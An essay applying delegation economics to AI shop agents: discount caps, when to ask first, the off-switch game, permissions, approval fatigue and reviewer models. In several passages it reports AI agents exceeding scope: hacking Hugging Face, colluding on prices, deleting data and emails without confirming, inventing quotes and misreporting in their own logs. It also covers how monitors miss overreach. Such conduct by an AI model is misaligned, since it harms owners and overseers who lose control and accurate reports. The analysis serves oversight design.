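An owner whose agent has sold metal cubes at a loss could take away its power over prices. But the agent talks to the customers and may know things the owner doesn't, such as that one customer wants thirty candles and will leave if charged full price. Economists have worked on this problem since 1977, when Bengt Holmström asked in his doctoral thesis how much freedom a principal should give an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes the thesis as the usual starting point of the theory.

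### A cap on discounts

Suppose the best discount for the owner varies by customer and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30%. The agent knows the right figure for each customer but always wants to give 6 percentage points more, perhaps because training has made it too eager to please. The owner doesn't know the right figure and can't correct the agent with bonuses or fines, so the owner can only decide which discounts to allow. Large mistakes are disproportionately bad, so the owner measures the damage by the square of the error.

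If the owner fixes every discount at 15%, the error can be up to 15 points either way, and the squared error averages 30²/12 = 75. If the agent chooses freely, it is always 6 points too generous, so the squared error is 36. The owner therefore does better by letting the biased agent decide than by ignoring what it knows. Capping the agent's discounts at 24% is better still, with an average squared error of 26.4.

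To find the best cap, call it c. The agent wants to exceed the cap whenever the right discount is above c − 6, and it then gives exactly c. In those cases the right discount is equally likely to be anything from c − 6 to 30, so it averages (c + 24)/2. A single figure that has to serve a range of cases does the least damage when it equals their average, so

c = (c + 24)/2, which gives c = 24.

The agent hits this cap when the right discount is above 18%, which happens 40% of the time. The squared error averages 12²/12 = 12 in those cases and is 36 in the rest, so the overall average is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 36 = 26.4. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition behind this calculation: the cap should be what the principal would choose if they knew only that the agent had hit it.

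All of the cap's benefit comes from customers who would otherwise get more than 24%. Ordinary customers get the same discounts as before, so someone who should get 5% still gets 11%. But if the right discount is 28%, both the owner and the agent would prefer to exceed the cap. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) points out the same drawback in the standard model. Avoiding it requires some way for the agent to ask for permission to go above 24%.

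If the agent leans b points too high, the same calculation gives a best cap of 30 − b, as long as b is at most 15.

| Agent's lean | Error with full discretion | Best cap | Error with the cap | Error with a fixed 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9 | 27% | 7.8 | 75 |
| 6 points | 36 | 24% | 26.4 | 75 |
| 10 points | 100 | 20% | 55.6 | 75 |
| 15 points | 225 | 15% | 75 | 75 |

Full discretion becomes worse than a fixed discount once the lean exceeds about 8.7 points, the square root of 75. Limited discretion is still worth granting until the lean reaches 15 points, half the range. At that point the best cap is 15% and the agent always gives the full 15%, so the owner has in effect fixed the discount.

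An agent can also be too stingy, like the simulated shopkeeper that ignored complaints deserving a refund. If it always aims for a discount 6 points too low, the best rule is a minimum discount of 6%, and the average error is again 26.4. An owner who sets only maximums assumes that the agent errs only by giving too much.

Caps on discounts are common in practice. *Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) studied industrial companies that let salespeople offer discounts up to a maximum.

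### When the owner knows less

The owner in the example knows how far the agent leans. Suppose instead that the agent is equally likely to have no lean or a lean of 12 points. The average is still 6, but the best single cap falls to about 21.5%, because squaring the errors gives the 12-point lean extra weight. If the agent has no lean, the cap only does harm, because it blocks 25% discounts that the agent would have given only when they were right. Armstrong (1995) noted in *Delegation and Discretion* that a limit that restrains an untrustworthy agent also handicaps a trustworthy one.

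*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that an owner who is sufficiently averse to large losses does better with a single cap for every agent than with a choice of terms meant to reveal which kind of agent it has. A single cap is convenient for a shop like Andon Market, which appears to have changed the model behind its manager more than once, because each new model may have a different bias.

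The example also assumes that large discounts are right as often as small ones, but in a gift shop, most customers should probably pay full price. Under Ball and Gao's assumptions, a cap is guaranteed to be the best rule for a 6-point lean if the likelihood of a discount being right falls by no more than about 15% with each extra point. If it falls faster, some other set of permitted discounts might be better.

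An owner who doesn't know these likelihoods could draw the cap at random. *Random Cap* (2026) shows that the best random cap hedges against this ignorance better than any fixed cap. A shop would have trouble using this result, because a customer who got a low cap could come back and try again.

Linking decisions is more practical. Suppose the agent chooses discounts for two unrelated customers, and the owner requires the discounts to add up to 30%. The agent would like to give both customers too much, but anything extra for one has to come from the other, so it splits the 30% according to which customer deserves more. The squared error is 37.5 per customer, however strong the agent's lean toward generosity. Separate caps do worse once the lean exceeds 7.5 points. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* proves that linking two decisions can keep discretion worthwhile even when the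 agent leans too far for separate caps to help, though the best link isn't always a limit on the total.

None of these rules helps much with an agent that wants the same thing whatever the circumstances. An agent that always gives the largest discount it can, as Claudius sometimes seemed to, will give everyone 24% and make no use of what it knows. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies agents of this kind and recommends a form of veto, in which the agent makes a proposal and the principal either accepts it or falls back on an alternative.

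### Who really decides

A veto works only if the owner uses it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. An owner can keep formal authority over every decision while having very little real authority.

In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the principal succeeds, she picks the one she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since a project chosen blindly would probably be worse. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead. Suppose a shop's owner looks into one decision in ten closely enough to judge it, and the agent works out what to do in eight out of ten. The owner then effectively decides 10% of the time and the agent 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%,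 although the owner could have overruled all of the agent's choices.

The owner's right to overrule is therefore poor evidence of control, and so is the owner never using it. An owner might leave a phone rule in place because it is sensible, or because nobody read it. Andon Labs saw Luna's rule and apparently chose not to act on it. Humans may not have looked at Luna's routine orders and shift changes. People at Andon Labs initiated the dismissal, so they had the formal authority and a large share of the real authority in that decision.

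Aghion and Tirole list several things that increase an agent's real authority, including overload, urgency and the principal's reputation for leaving subordinates alone in small matters. The first two apply to an agent that runs a shop. If Luna makes 40 decisions a day and a human needs five minutes to understand each one, checking them all takes more than three hours. A customer at the till won't wait hours for an answer. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) analyse a principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents. An owner is in a similar position with an agent that starts each session with little memory. When the agents' bias is small, it is usually best to let them decide up to a threshold.

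An owner can also let the agent act first and review the decision later, which Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*. Reversing a decision takes effort, so the owner does it only when the damage is large enough. If undoing a price change takes $50 worth of effort, the owner will leave alone any mistake that costs less than $50, and the agent has real authority over decisions with less than that at stake. This is close to how Luna handles most stock and scheduling.

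### Does oversight make an agent lazy?

Aghion and Tirole also found that close oversight can discourage an agent from making an effort. Investigating projects is a burden on the agent, and he benefits fully only if the principal doesn't replace his choice with her own. If she has a probability E of being well enough informed to do that, and getting his way is worth b to him, the return on extra effort is (1 − E)b. He therefore investigates less when she investigates more, so she may gain by giving up her right to overrule him or by being too busy to use it.

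This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to software. An agent like Luna doesn't pay for the computation it uses, and it has no free time to protect or career to advance. Aghion and Tirole also argue that a company may delegate decisions that matter a lot to an employee, such as how he dresses, because he will then accept lower pay. A language model doesn't need to be persuaded to take the job, so one of their two main reasons for delegating formal authority doesn't apply.

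A similar effect could arise in other ways. An agent that reads in its prompt that a human will check everything might do less checking itself, because people often write less careful drafts when they expect an editor. Training could also teach a model to leave problems for a reviewer who always fixes them. An experimenter could easily test both possibilities by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a statement that someone will review the work, then counting how often it verifies a price or a delivery date before answering. Luna's early caution about pricing looks a little like lost initiative, but Luna says the caution ended after a single instruction from Leah Stamm to stop deferring, which suggests a habit rather than a calculation about effort.

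Even among people, oversight doesn't always reduce effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones in which everybody knows in advance which action is wrong, such as embezzling money, and more monitoring improves behaviour. An owner who checks whether an agent has invented a supplier's quote is therefore not risking the loss of effort that their model describes.

The same question applies to a more elaborate idea from Ball and Gao. Their agent starts out ignorant but can learn the facts with some effort. If his bias is small, the principal should forbid the decisions near the one he would make in ignorance. In the discount example, an agent that hasn't looked into the customer would give 21%, which is the 15% average plus its 6-point bias. If the owner bans discounts close to 21%, the agent has more reason to investigate instead of guessing. Under some conditions the principal even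 prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because this punishment for ignorance then does her less harm. With software, the owner can get the research more directly by requiring it in the prompt. Claudius checked prices and delivery times once its prompt required it to.

The theory still applies to the owner, who is human. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal investigates less when the agent works harder and when their preferences are more alike. The owner of an agent that handles nearly everything well therefore checks its decisions less, so the rare bad ones are more likely to get through.

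### When to ask first

An agent with a cap knows when it has reached its limit, but most decisions in a shop don't come with a number attached. For these, the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the chance that the principal would disapprove of an action, L the loss if the agent takes an action the principal disapproves of, and k the cost of asking, including the principal's time and any harm from the delay. If the agent just acts, it loses pL on average. If it asks, it loses k, because the principal will stop a bad action before it happens. So the agent should ask when

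pL > k.

The figures in this table are invented. Asking normally costs $3, which is five minutes of the owner's time at $36 an hour. Asking about the sweatshirt costs $10 because the customer is waiting and may lose interest.

| Action | Chance of disapproval | Loss if disapproved | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 off a candle | 10% | $2 | $0.20 | $3 | Act |
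| A $70 sweatshirt as a gift | 30% | $70 | $21 | $10 | Ask |
| A stricter phone rule for staff | 40% | $300 | $120 | $3 | Ask |

The sweatshirt result depends on what the shop loses. If it paid $35 for the sweatshirt and can easily get another, the expected loss is $10.50 and the agent's options are about equally good. The phone rule is a much clearer case. It isn't urgent, and its cost grows for as long as it stands. At $5 a day in lost goodwill, the cost reaches $300 in 60 days. The agent should ask unless it is at least 99% sure that the owner would approve.

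If the agent gives the discount ten times a day, it gives away $600 over 30 days. With a 10% chance that the owner objects to such discounts, the expected loss is $60. A single $3 question about the whole practice is well worth asking, even though asking about each candle would cost more than it saves. An agent that considers each sale separately, as Luna did with late arrivals, will never ask about the practice as a whole.

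The agent could also do nothing. If the action would gain G when the owner approves, asking is better than doing nothing only if (1 − p)G > k. Asking about a plan that could gain $2 isn't worthwhile if the question costs $3. But if the plan is to replace sixty missing candles before a street fair, an agent that drops the idea because it is unsure of its authority has probably made a worse mistake than one that sends an unnecessary message.

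In the scheme that *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives, an agent can keep to a default action or apply for a range of discretion, which it receives with some fixed probability. Applying is free and a refused agent can still take the default, so the chance of approval doesn't affect when applying is worthwhile. If each application costs $3, however, an owner who nearly always refuses will stop hearing about even good ideas.

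### Where the rule fails

The agent has to estimate p, and its estimate can be badly wrong. If it puts the chance of disapproval for the sweatshirt at 2% when it is really 30%, it calculates an expected loss of $1.40 and gives the sweatshirt away. An outsider can also cause the error, as when Katherine Long's forged minutes made disapproval seem unlikely when it was nearly certain. An agent that relies on its own estimate will be most confident when someone has successfully deceived it, so an owner has good reason to name some actions that always need approval.

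The owner's answer may be wrong too. If the owner notices a bad proposal only with probability s, asking prevents an expected loss of spL, so the agent should ask when spL > k. An owner who approves nine out of ten bad proposals without reading them has an s of 0.1, and the question about the sweatshirt is then worth $2.10 instead of $21. Frequent questions probably lower s, since people read the fortieth request of the day less carefully than the first. The agent can also lower s by withholding information. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's may do this, because she could use the information to overrule him.

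The estimate matters much more when an action is irreversible. Suppose that deleting an old database might cost $100,000 and that asking a question costs $3. The agent should ask if the chance of disaster is more than about 1 in 33,000. By that rule, it should ask if the risk is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 100,000, and no one can reliably tell those risks apart in such a case. Averages are also the wrong measure if a single loss would close the business. A simpler instruction, to ask before doing anything that can't be undone, will waste some of the owner's time but doesn't depend on a number that nobody knows. It would have applied when one of Andon Labs' agents publicly posted a salary.

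The rule also accounts only for the principal's disapproval. If an owner would approve a price-fixing agreement or an unlawful rota, p is close to zero and the agent goes ahead without asking. Asking wouldn't help, since the owner would say yes. Adding the losses of customers and workers to L doesn't fix this, because an owner's consent can't make up for harm to people who didn't consent. The agent should refuse in these cases, so the limit has to come from somewhere other than the owner's wishes.

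### Instructions with gaps

More detailed instructions can't fully solve these problems for an owner. Economists who study *incomplete contracts* start from the observation that no contract covers every case. The parties can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and a court may be unable to check whether someone kept to a vague term such as "reasonable effort". When the contract doesn't cover a situation, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal and agent can't describe projects in advance, so their contract only allocates authority over them.

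"Run the shop and make a profit" is an extremely incomplete contract. A human manager's contract has gaps too, but law, custom and good sense fill most of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a 2018 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares the goal a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, because the designer can't specify the right behaviour in every situation. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room finds a vase in its way. A human worker would walk round the vase without being told, because everyone understands that the job doesn't include breaking the employer's belongings, but the robot has only its reward to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should try to build systems that can fill gaps from a community's norms, as people do, as well as trying to write better goals.

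Language models are in some ways better placed than that robot, since they have read a great deal about how people expect one another to behave. But a model can recognise a norm and still break it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) discusses an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security evaluations. According to the investigation it cites, the agents recognised that the hacking was out of scope and some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely limited what they did.

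More detailed instructions still help. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, stating what the user had consented to sharply reduced overreach. But the owner also has to decide what the agent should do when the instructions don't cover a case. An agent that may do anything not forbidden will act too often, while one that must ask about anything not expressly allowed will ask about trivial things such as string and wrapping paper. The ask-first rule lies between these extremes, and it works only if the agent doubts its own reading of what the owner wants.

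### Why doubt makes an agent defer

The off-switch game shows why that doubt is useful. Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2016 to find out when a machine whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences would let that human switch it off. The machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

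Suppose a shop agent thinks its plan has a 70% chance of making the owner $50 and a 30% chance of costing the owner $70. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $70 = $14 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the agent waits for the owner to decide, and the owner knows whether the plan would make or lose money, the owner will allow it only if it would make money. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × $50 = $35 on average.

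The $21 advantage of waiting is the chance of disapproval times the loss, the same pL as in the ask-first rule. The original game has no cost of asking, so the agent has a reason to defer whenever it is unsure whether the human would approve. An agent that is certain has no such reason, even if it is wrong.

Human error weakens the case for waiting. If the owner makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × $35 − 0.2 × $21 = $23.80, still more than acting. Once the owner is wrong more than 37.5% of the time, the agent does better by ignoring the owner. An agent might reach that conclusion about a manager who approves everything at midnight, and it would be hard to fault the arithmetic.

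The game is an argument about how to design an agent, not a description of how today's shop agents work. Its machine's only goal is to serve the human's interests, and it accurately tracks its uncertainty about them. Developers don't write such a goal into language models, and nobody has shown that Luna calculates anything similar when it edits a handbook. The more modest practical lesson is that a prompt telling an agent to be confident and stop asking removes the doubt that gives it a reason to defer, so an owner who writes such a prompt should say which decisions it covers.

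### How far to go

People who accept most of this theory can still disagree about how much to delegate. Some favour wide discretion with review afterwards. This makes full use of what the agent knows, saves an overloaded owner work and avoids losing customers who won't wait. It is probably the right approach for stock and prices in a small shop, as long as there is a cap, because a bad order of candles costs little and the owner learns from it.

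This argument is much less convincing for decisions about staff. A worker has already lived under a bad rule by the time anyone reviews it, and the review depends on records that the agent may keep as badly as Luna kept its attendance log. Aghion and Tirole's version also assumes that a principal can reverse a decision at some loss, but the disclosure of a secret can't be reversed.

Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, argues instead that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and priorities with their human user. Agents could still do extensive work and direct other agents within an approved mandate without step-by-step approval, but they would refer any commitment beyond it to the user.

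Sunehag's main worry is about groups of agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in separate runs left messages in shared files for later agents, and those that read them abandoned their own tasks to join collective projects. He fears that household devices could similarly pass requests to one another until they were working towards purposes nobody had authorised. The rival operators that agreed on drink prices in Andon Labs' simulations fit his concern well, since each made a commitment to the others that no owner had approved.

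Every sale is a commitment, though, so this position depends on how the owner writes the mandate. If it is too narrow, customers can't make ordinary purchases, like the two visitors to Andon Market who couldn't buy a mug. A workable mandate would let the agent make ordinary sales and purchases but leave to a human anything that binds people for longer, such as a staff rule, an exclusive supply contract or a deal with a competitor. This distinction is easier to apply than an estimate of p, because an agent can usually tell whether it is making a lasting promise even when it can't tell whether the owner would mind.

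The most restrictive position is that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face took this position in 2025, arguing that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The calculations above give it some support, because they all depend on a principal being able to set a cap, answer a question or reverse a mistake. A principal can do none of these with an agent that nobody can stop or correct. The harm may also fall on people who never chose to use the agent.

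A ban on full autonomy would restrict a shopkeeper less than it might seem. Feng and colleagues, who classify agents by the role left to the user, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. Under the ban, an agent could still buy candles on its own within a spending cap, as long as a human could cancel the order. Businesses where a human could intervene but never does are harder cases, because they formally comply with the ban while the agent has nearly all the real authority.

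## How limits are set and whether they hold

An owner who has decided how much to delegate still has to make the agent keep to that limit. How firmly a limit holds depends largely on at what point it acts. A language model only produces text. The framework around it, called the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), turns that text into actions such as sending an email. Instructions and training influence what the model tries to do. Permissions, spending caps and approval gates act later, so they can stop an action that the model has already chosen. Logs and appeals come after the action, so they help only if someone can still put things right.

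### Instructions and trained norms

Written instructions are the least binding limit and the easiest to set. The owner types a sentence that applies at once, even to matters that no software setting covers, such as how to speak to a worker who is late. Qu and colleagues found that a clear statement of what the agent may do can prevent a lot of overreach.

Instructions don't cover situations the owner didn't foresee, and agents sometimes fail to follow them even in situations the owner did foresee. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. Long lists of instructions also make an agent more likely to lose track of one of them.

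Trained norms come with the model and apply where the owner has written nothing. Luna runs on Claude models, and the main statement of their norms is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026. Anthropic uses the document in training and expects to keep revising it. The company wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want different content. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug would want to hear about any others, but Claude doesn't have to fix them.

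The bug example is close to a rule about side effects, that an agent should mention a problem it notices without assuming it should fix it. In the shop, that would mean telling the owner that a worker was on the phone and not changing the handbook. But Andon Labs had put Luna in charge of the staff, and a manager's job includes dealing with problems as well as reporting them. The norm doesn't settle where Luna's job ends if the owner hasn't defined it.

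Anthropic wants Claude to seek clarification if a request is genuinely ambiguous, but counts unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. It also writes that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Claude should refuse actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even if a user requests them. Beyond a few firm rules, the company prefers to train judgment, because rules fail in unanticipated situations. The drawback is that an owner can't predict exactly what Claude will refuse to do.

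Training also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with the other side in a negotiation, yet Claude models invented rival quotes in Andon Labs' simulations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document. An owner gets these norms for free but doesn't choose them, and may get slightly different ones with the next model.

### Permissions and spending caps

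A tool permission determines which actions the harness will carry out. If the agent has no access to the payroll, it can't change anyone's pay, even if it has what seems like a good reason or has been convinced by a forged letter.

Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. Luna needs email to order candles, but it can also use that account to send a supplier an invented quote. A permission can also be broader than anyone realises, as with the access token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database. Narrow permissions, on the other hand, can block ordinary sales, as when two visitors to Andon Market couldn't buy mugs.

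Someone also has to work out what each tool can do. Most owners would rather write "never delete anything" than study a list of technical commands, so Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, based on their descriptions. The owner's rule then covers every tool in the relevant category. When Yan simulated rules forbidding one kind of action, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be the only barrier.

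Spending caps are firmer still if the bank enforces them, because the agent has nobody to persuade. The owner needs a weekly cap as well as a cap on each purchase, since an agent with a $200 limit per purchase can still spend $2,000 a day by making ten purchases. With a weekly cap of $1,000, the agent can't spend more than that even if it becomes convinced that it should.

Spending caps don't cover much of what a shop can lose, because discounts and store credit involve no spending. The agent that gave a customer $50,000 of store credit would have stayed within any spending cap, and so would Claudius when it sold tungsten cubes below cost. Discounts and credit need limits in the till software. A cap can also block a good purchase, because it applies regardless of what the agent buys. With a $500 limit, the shop agent could not have placed its $600 express order for candles. Luna's reported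 cap of about $100,000 was as large as the shop's opening balance, so it could prevent debt but not much waste.

### Why frequent requests for approval lose their value

An approval gate blocks an action as firmly as a missing permission does, until a human approves it. It keeps useful actions possible, but it takes the owner's time, delays the work and depends on the owner paying attention.

Programming agents provide most of the evidence about that attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%)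 refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Some of that decline may reflect which testers were still working, since those who got through 50 requests may have been quick and careless from the start. The testers also weren't using their own code, so they had little to lose. But even the early rate is very low for a safeguard.

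When most of an agent's requests are harmless, approving any single request without reading it can be sensible. Suppose that one request in 1,000 would cost the owner $100. An unread approval then costs 10 cents on average, while a minute of careful reading costs 60 cents at $36 an hour. If the agent sends only doubtful requests and one in 20 is bad, an unread approval costs $5 on average, and reading is worth the time.

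The owner isn't justified in approving requests unread when one bad approval could cost $100,000. If one request in 1,000 is that harmful, reading each one is worth $100 on average. But a request to delete the only copy of a database can look much like the routine requests around it, and the owner has learned from those that nothing goes wrong after clicking yes.

People push back more often when a request gives them more to decide. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code puts to them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans probably need changing more often than single actions do, so attention may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that an owner would get more from reviewing next week's rota as a whole than from approving 14 shifts one by one.

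### Letting another model review the requests

In Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic lets harmless actions go ahead and has a second model review the rest. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking a human. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026.

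The reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six that the reviewer would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the reviewer alone.

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

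A smaller test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more relevant to overreach. It used 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent because both have to infer what the user authorised from a few words. The reviewer rarely interrupts ordinary work, blocking only 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000.

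The programmer Simon Willison thinks such a reviewer is better than asking people to click OK every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather find a way to run agents without access to tools or data that could do harm. His caution is reasonable, since Anthropic sells the product it tested. A shop manager would also give the reviewer a harder job than a programmer does, because an unfair staff rule is ordinary prose and lacks the recognisable form of a command that deletes files.

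### How people supervise agents in practice

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. These figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default, so users had to change a setting to let the agent run this way.

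Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

Watching an agent work is effective for programming, where people can run the code to see whether it is right and most turns are short (the median is about 45 seconds). It would work less well for a shop. Nobody watches Luna while it schedules shifts or answers emails, and people can't run a test to find out whether a message to a worker is tactless.

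Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asks for approval or confirmation before an action. Most of its questions therefore seem to be about how to do the work, and an agent can be good at asking those but still fail to notice that it needs permission.

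Anthropic also examined 998,481 uses of tools by agents its customers had built. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. That figure is probably too high, because the model used to classify the data sometimes labeled uses as involving a human when they did not. Human involvement was lower for highly complex goals (67%) than for minimally complex ones (87%), even though mistakes in complex work may be harder to spot.

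About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that is right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce one request per 125 actions, few enough for a person to read. The share would be higher in a shop, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible and Luna sends a lot of email. Nearly half of the actions in the sample, by contrast, were software work.

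### An experiment with users' own rules

Owners could also avoid repeated requests by deciding their answers in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Of the 121 people who completed the study, 113 remained after Yan applied exclusion rules set beforehand. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, with a trip to the airport in the middle. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond what the user had requested.

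| Consequence | Required actions | Overreaching actions |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Book a $35 ride to the airport | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Sending or publishing | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; send a colleague a meeting invitation | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Deleting | Bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
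| Reading private information | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages |
| None of these | Search the inbox; add the trip to the calendar; correct its time; look up the journey time; draft an itinerary | None |

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight through and referring ten to the group, including all seven overreaching ones. Before the day began, the third group chose one rule for each of the four consequences: do it automatically, ask me first, or never do it. Actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

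| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach requests that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so each let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions go ahead.

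The rules reduced requests by about 40% compared with approving everything but didn't reliably save time. Setting them up took roughly half a minute, which cancelled most of the time saved over a single day. Over a month, the saving would grow while the set-up time stayed the same.

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for ten, so most of the rules left the decision for later. Asking made some sense for spending, sending and deleting, because those rules had to cover both wanted and unwanted actions. The day's tasks didn't require any private information, so choosing "never" for that rule wouldn't have interfered with them, but only ten of the 35 participants did. If everyone had, it would have prevented 36 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

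Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that reached them, and another 15 ran automatically, so 148 went ahead. If participants had refused as often as the first group did, about 95 would have gone ahead, and the rules would have protected people slightly better than approving every action.

Yan's experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. One possibility is that people who had just written rules felt they had already done the checking. Another is that the strictest people had chosen "never", which left more lenient people to answer the requests. That would raise the approval rate even if nobody judged the requests differently, but it can't explain why more overreach went ahead across the whole group. Yan could test the first explanation by having some participants write rules and then asking them about every action, regardless of those rules.

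It is less clear whether these approvals were mistakes, since a principal who approves an action in advance extends the agent's mandate to cover it. The call to the airport looks like a case of this. It was probably a welcome suggestion, and 88% of the first group approved it. Other approvals look more like lapses. Before the simulated day, participants had said which kinds of action they would never allow. They later received 56 requests for overreaching actions of kinds they had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them.

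In the group with the model, much depended on what happened after a referral. The model flagged every overreaching action, but people then approved 46% of them. Blocking all ten actions that the model referred would have prevented every overreach, but it would also have left the user without a ride to the airport.

The first group also did better than Anthropic's testers. It refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, while the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Seven of the group's 18 requests deserved suspicion, and each request described its action in plain language. The testers faced one dangerous command in a long series of technical ones. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the result fits the idea that people read requests when a fair share of them might be wrong.

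All of this took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Assignment to the groups was also not entirely random, because Yan recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Among those recruited before that, however, the gap was slightly larger (25 points).

Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", how often a rule will bring a decision back to them, and proposing narrower rules once a pattern appears. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A shop could handle price changes this way, but the countdown would protect only an owner who was looking at the screen.

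### Logs and later review

A log lets the owner reverse a decision, correct the agent or notice a habit, but it prevents nothing by itself. It doesn't slow the agent down, so it suits decisions that are easy to undo. The main drawback is the time someone spends reading it.

Who writes the log matters. Luna recorded a 91-minute late opening as "no issue" in its own log. Records that the software produces automatically, such as the time of the first sale or the text of each sent email, don't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work.

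An owner can catch repeated mistakes without reading everything, by checking a random sample of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent makes 40 decisions a day and the owner checks four. A single bad decision has a 10% chance of being among them. But if the agent makes the same mistake once a day for 30 days, the chance that the owner sees it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. An owner checking this way would probably have noticed that Luna was excusing every late arrival, but would probably have missed the day an Andon Labs agent published a salary.

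Later review also depends on what the reviewer objects to. An owner might like a new phone rule and leave it in place, even though the staff consider it unfair. The people under a rule are often the first to notice what is wrong with it, so they need a way to be heard.

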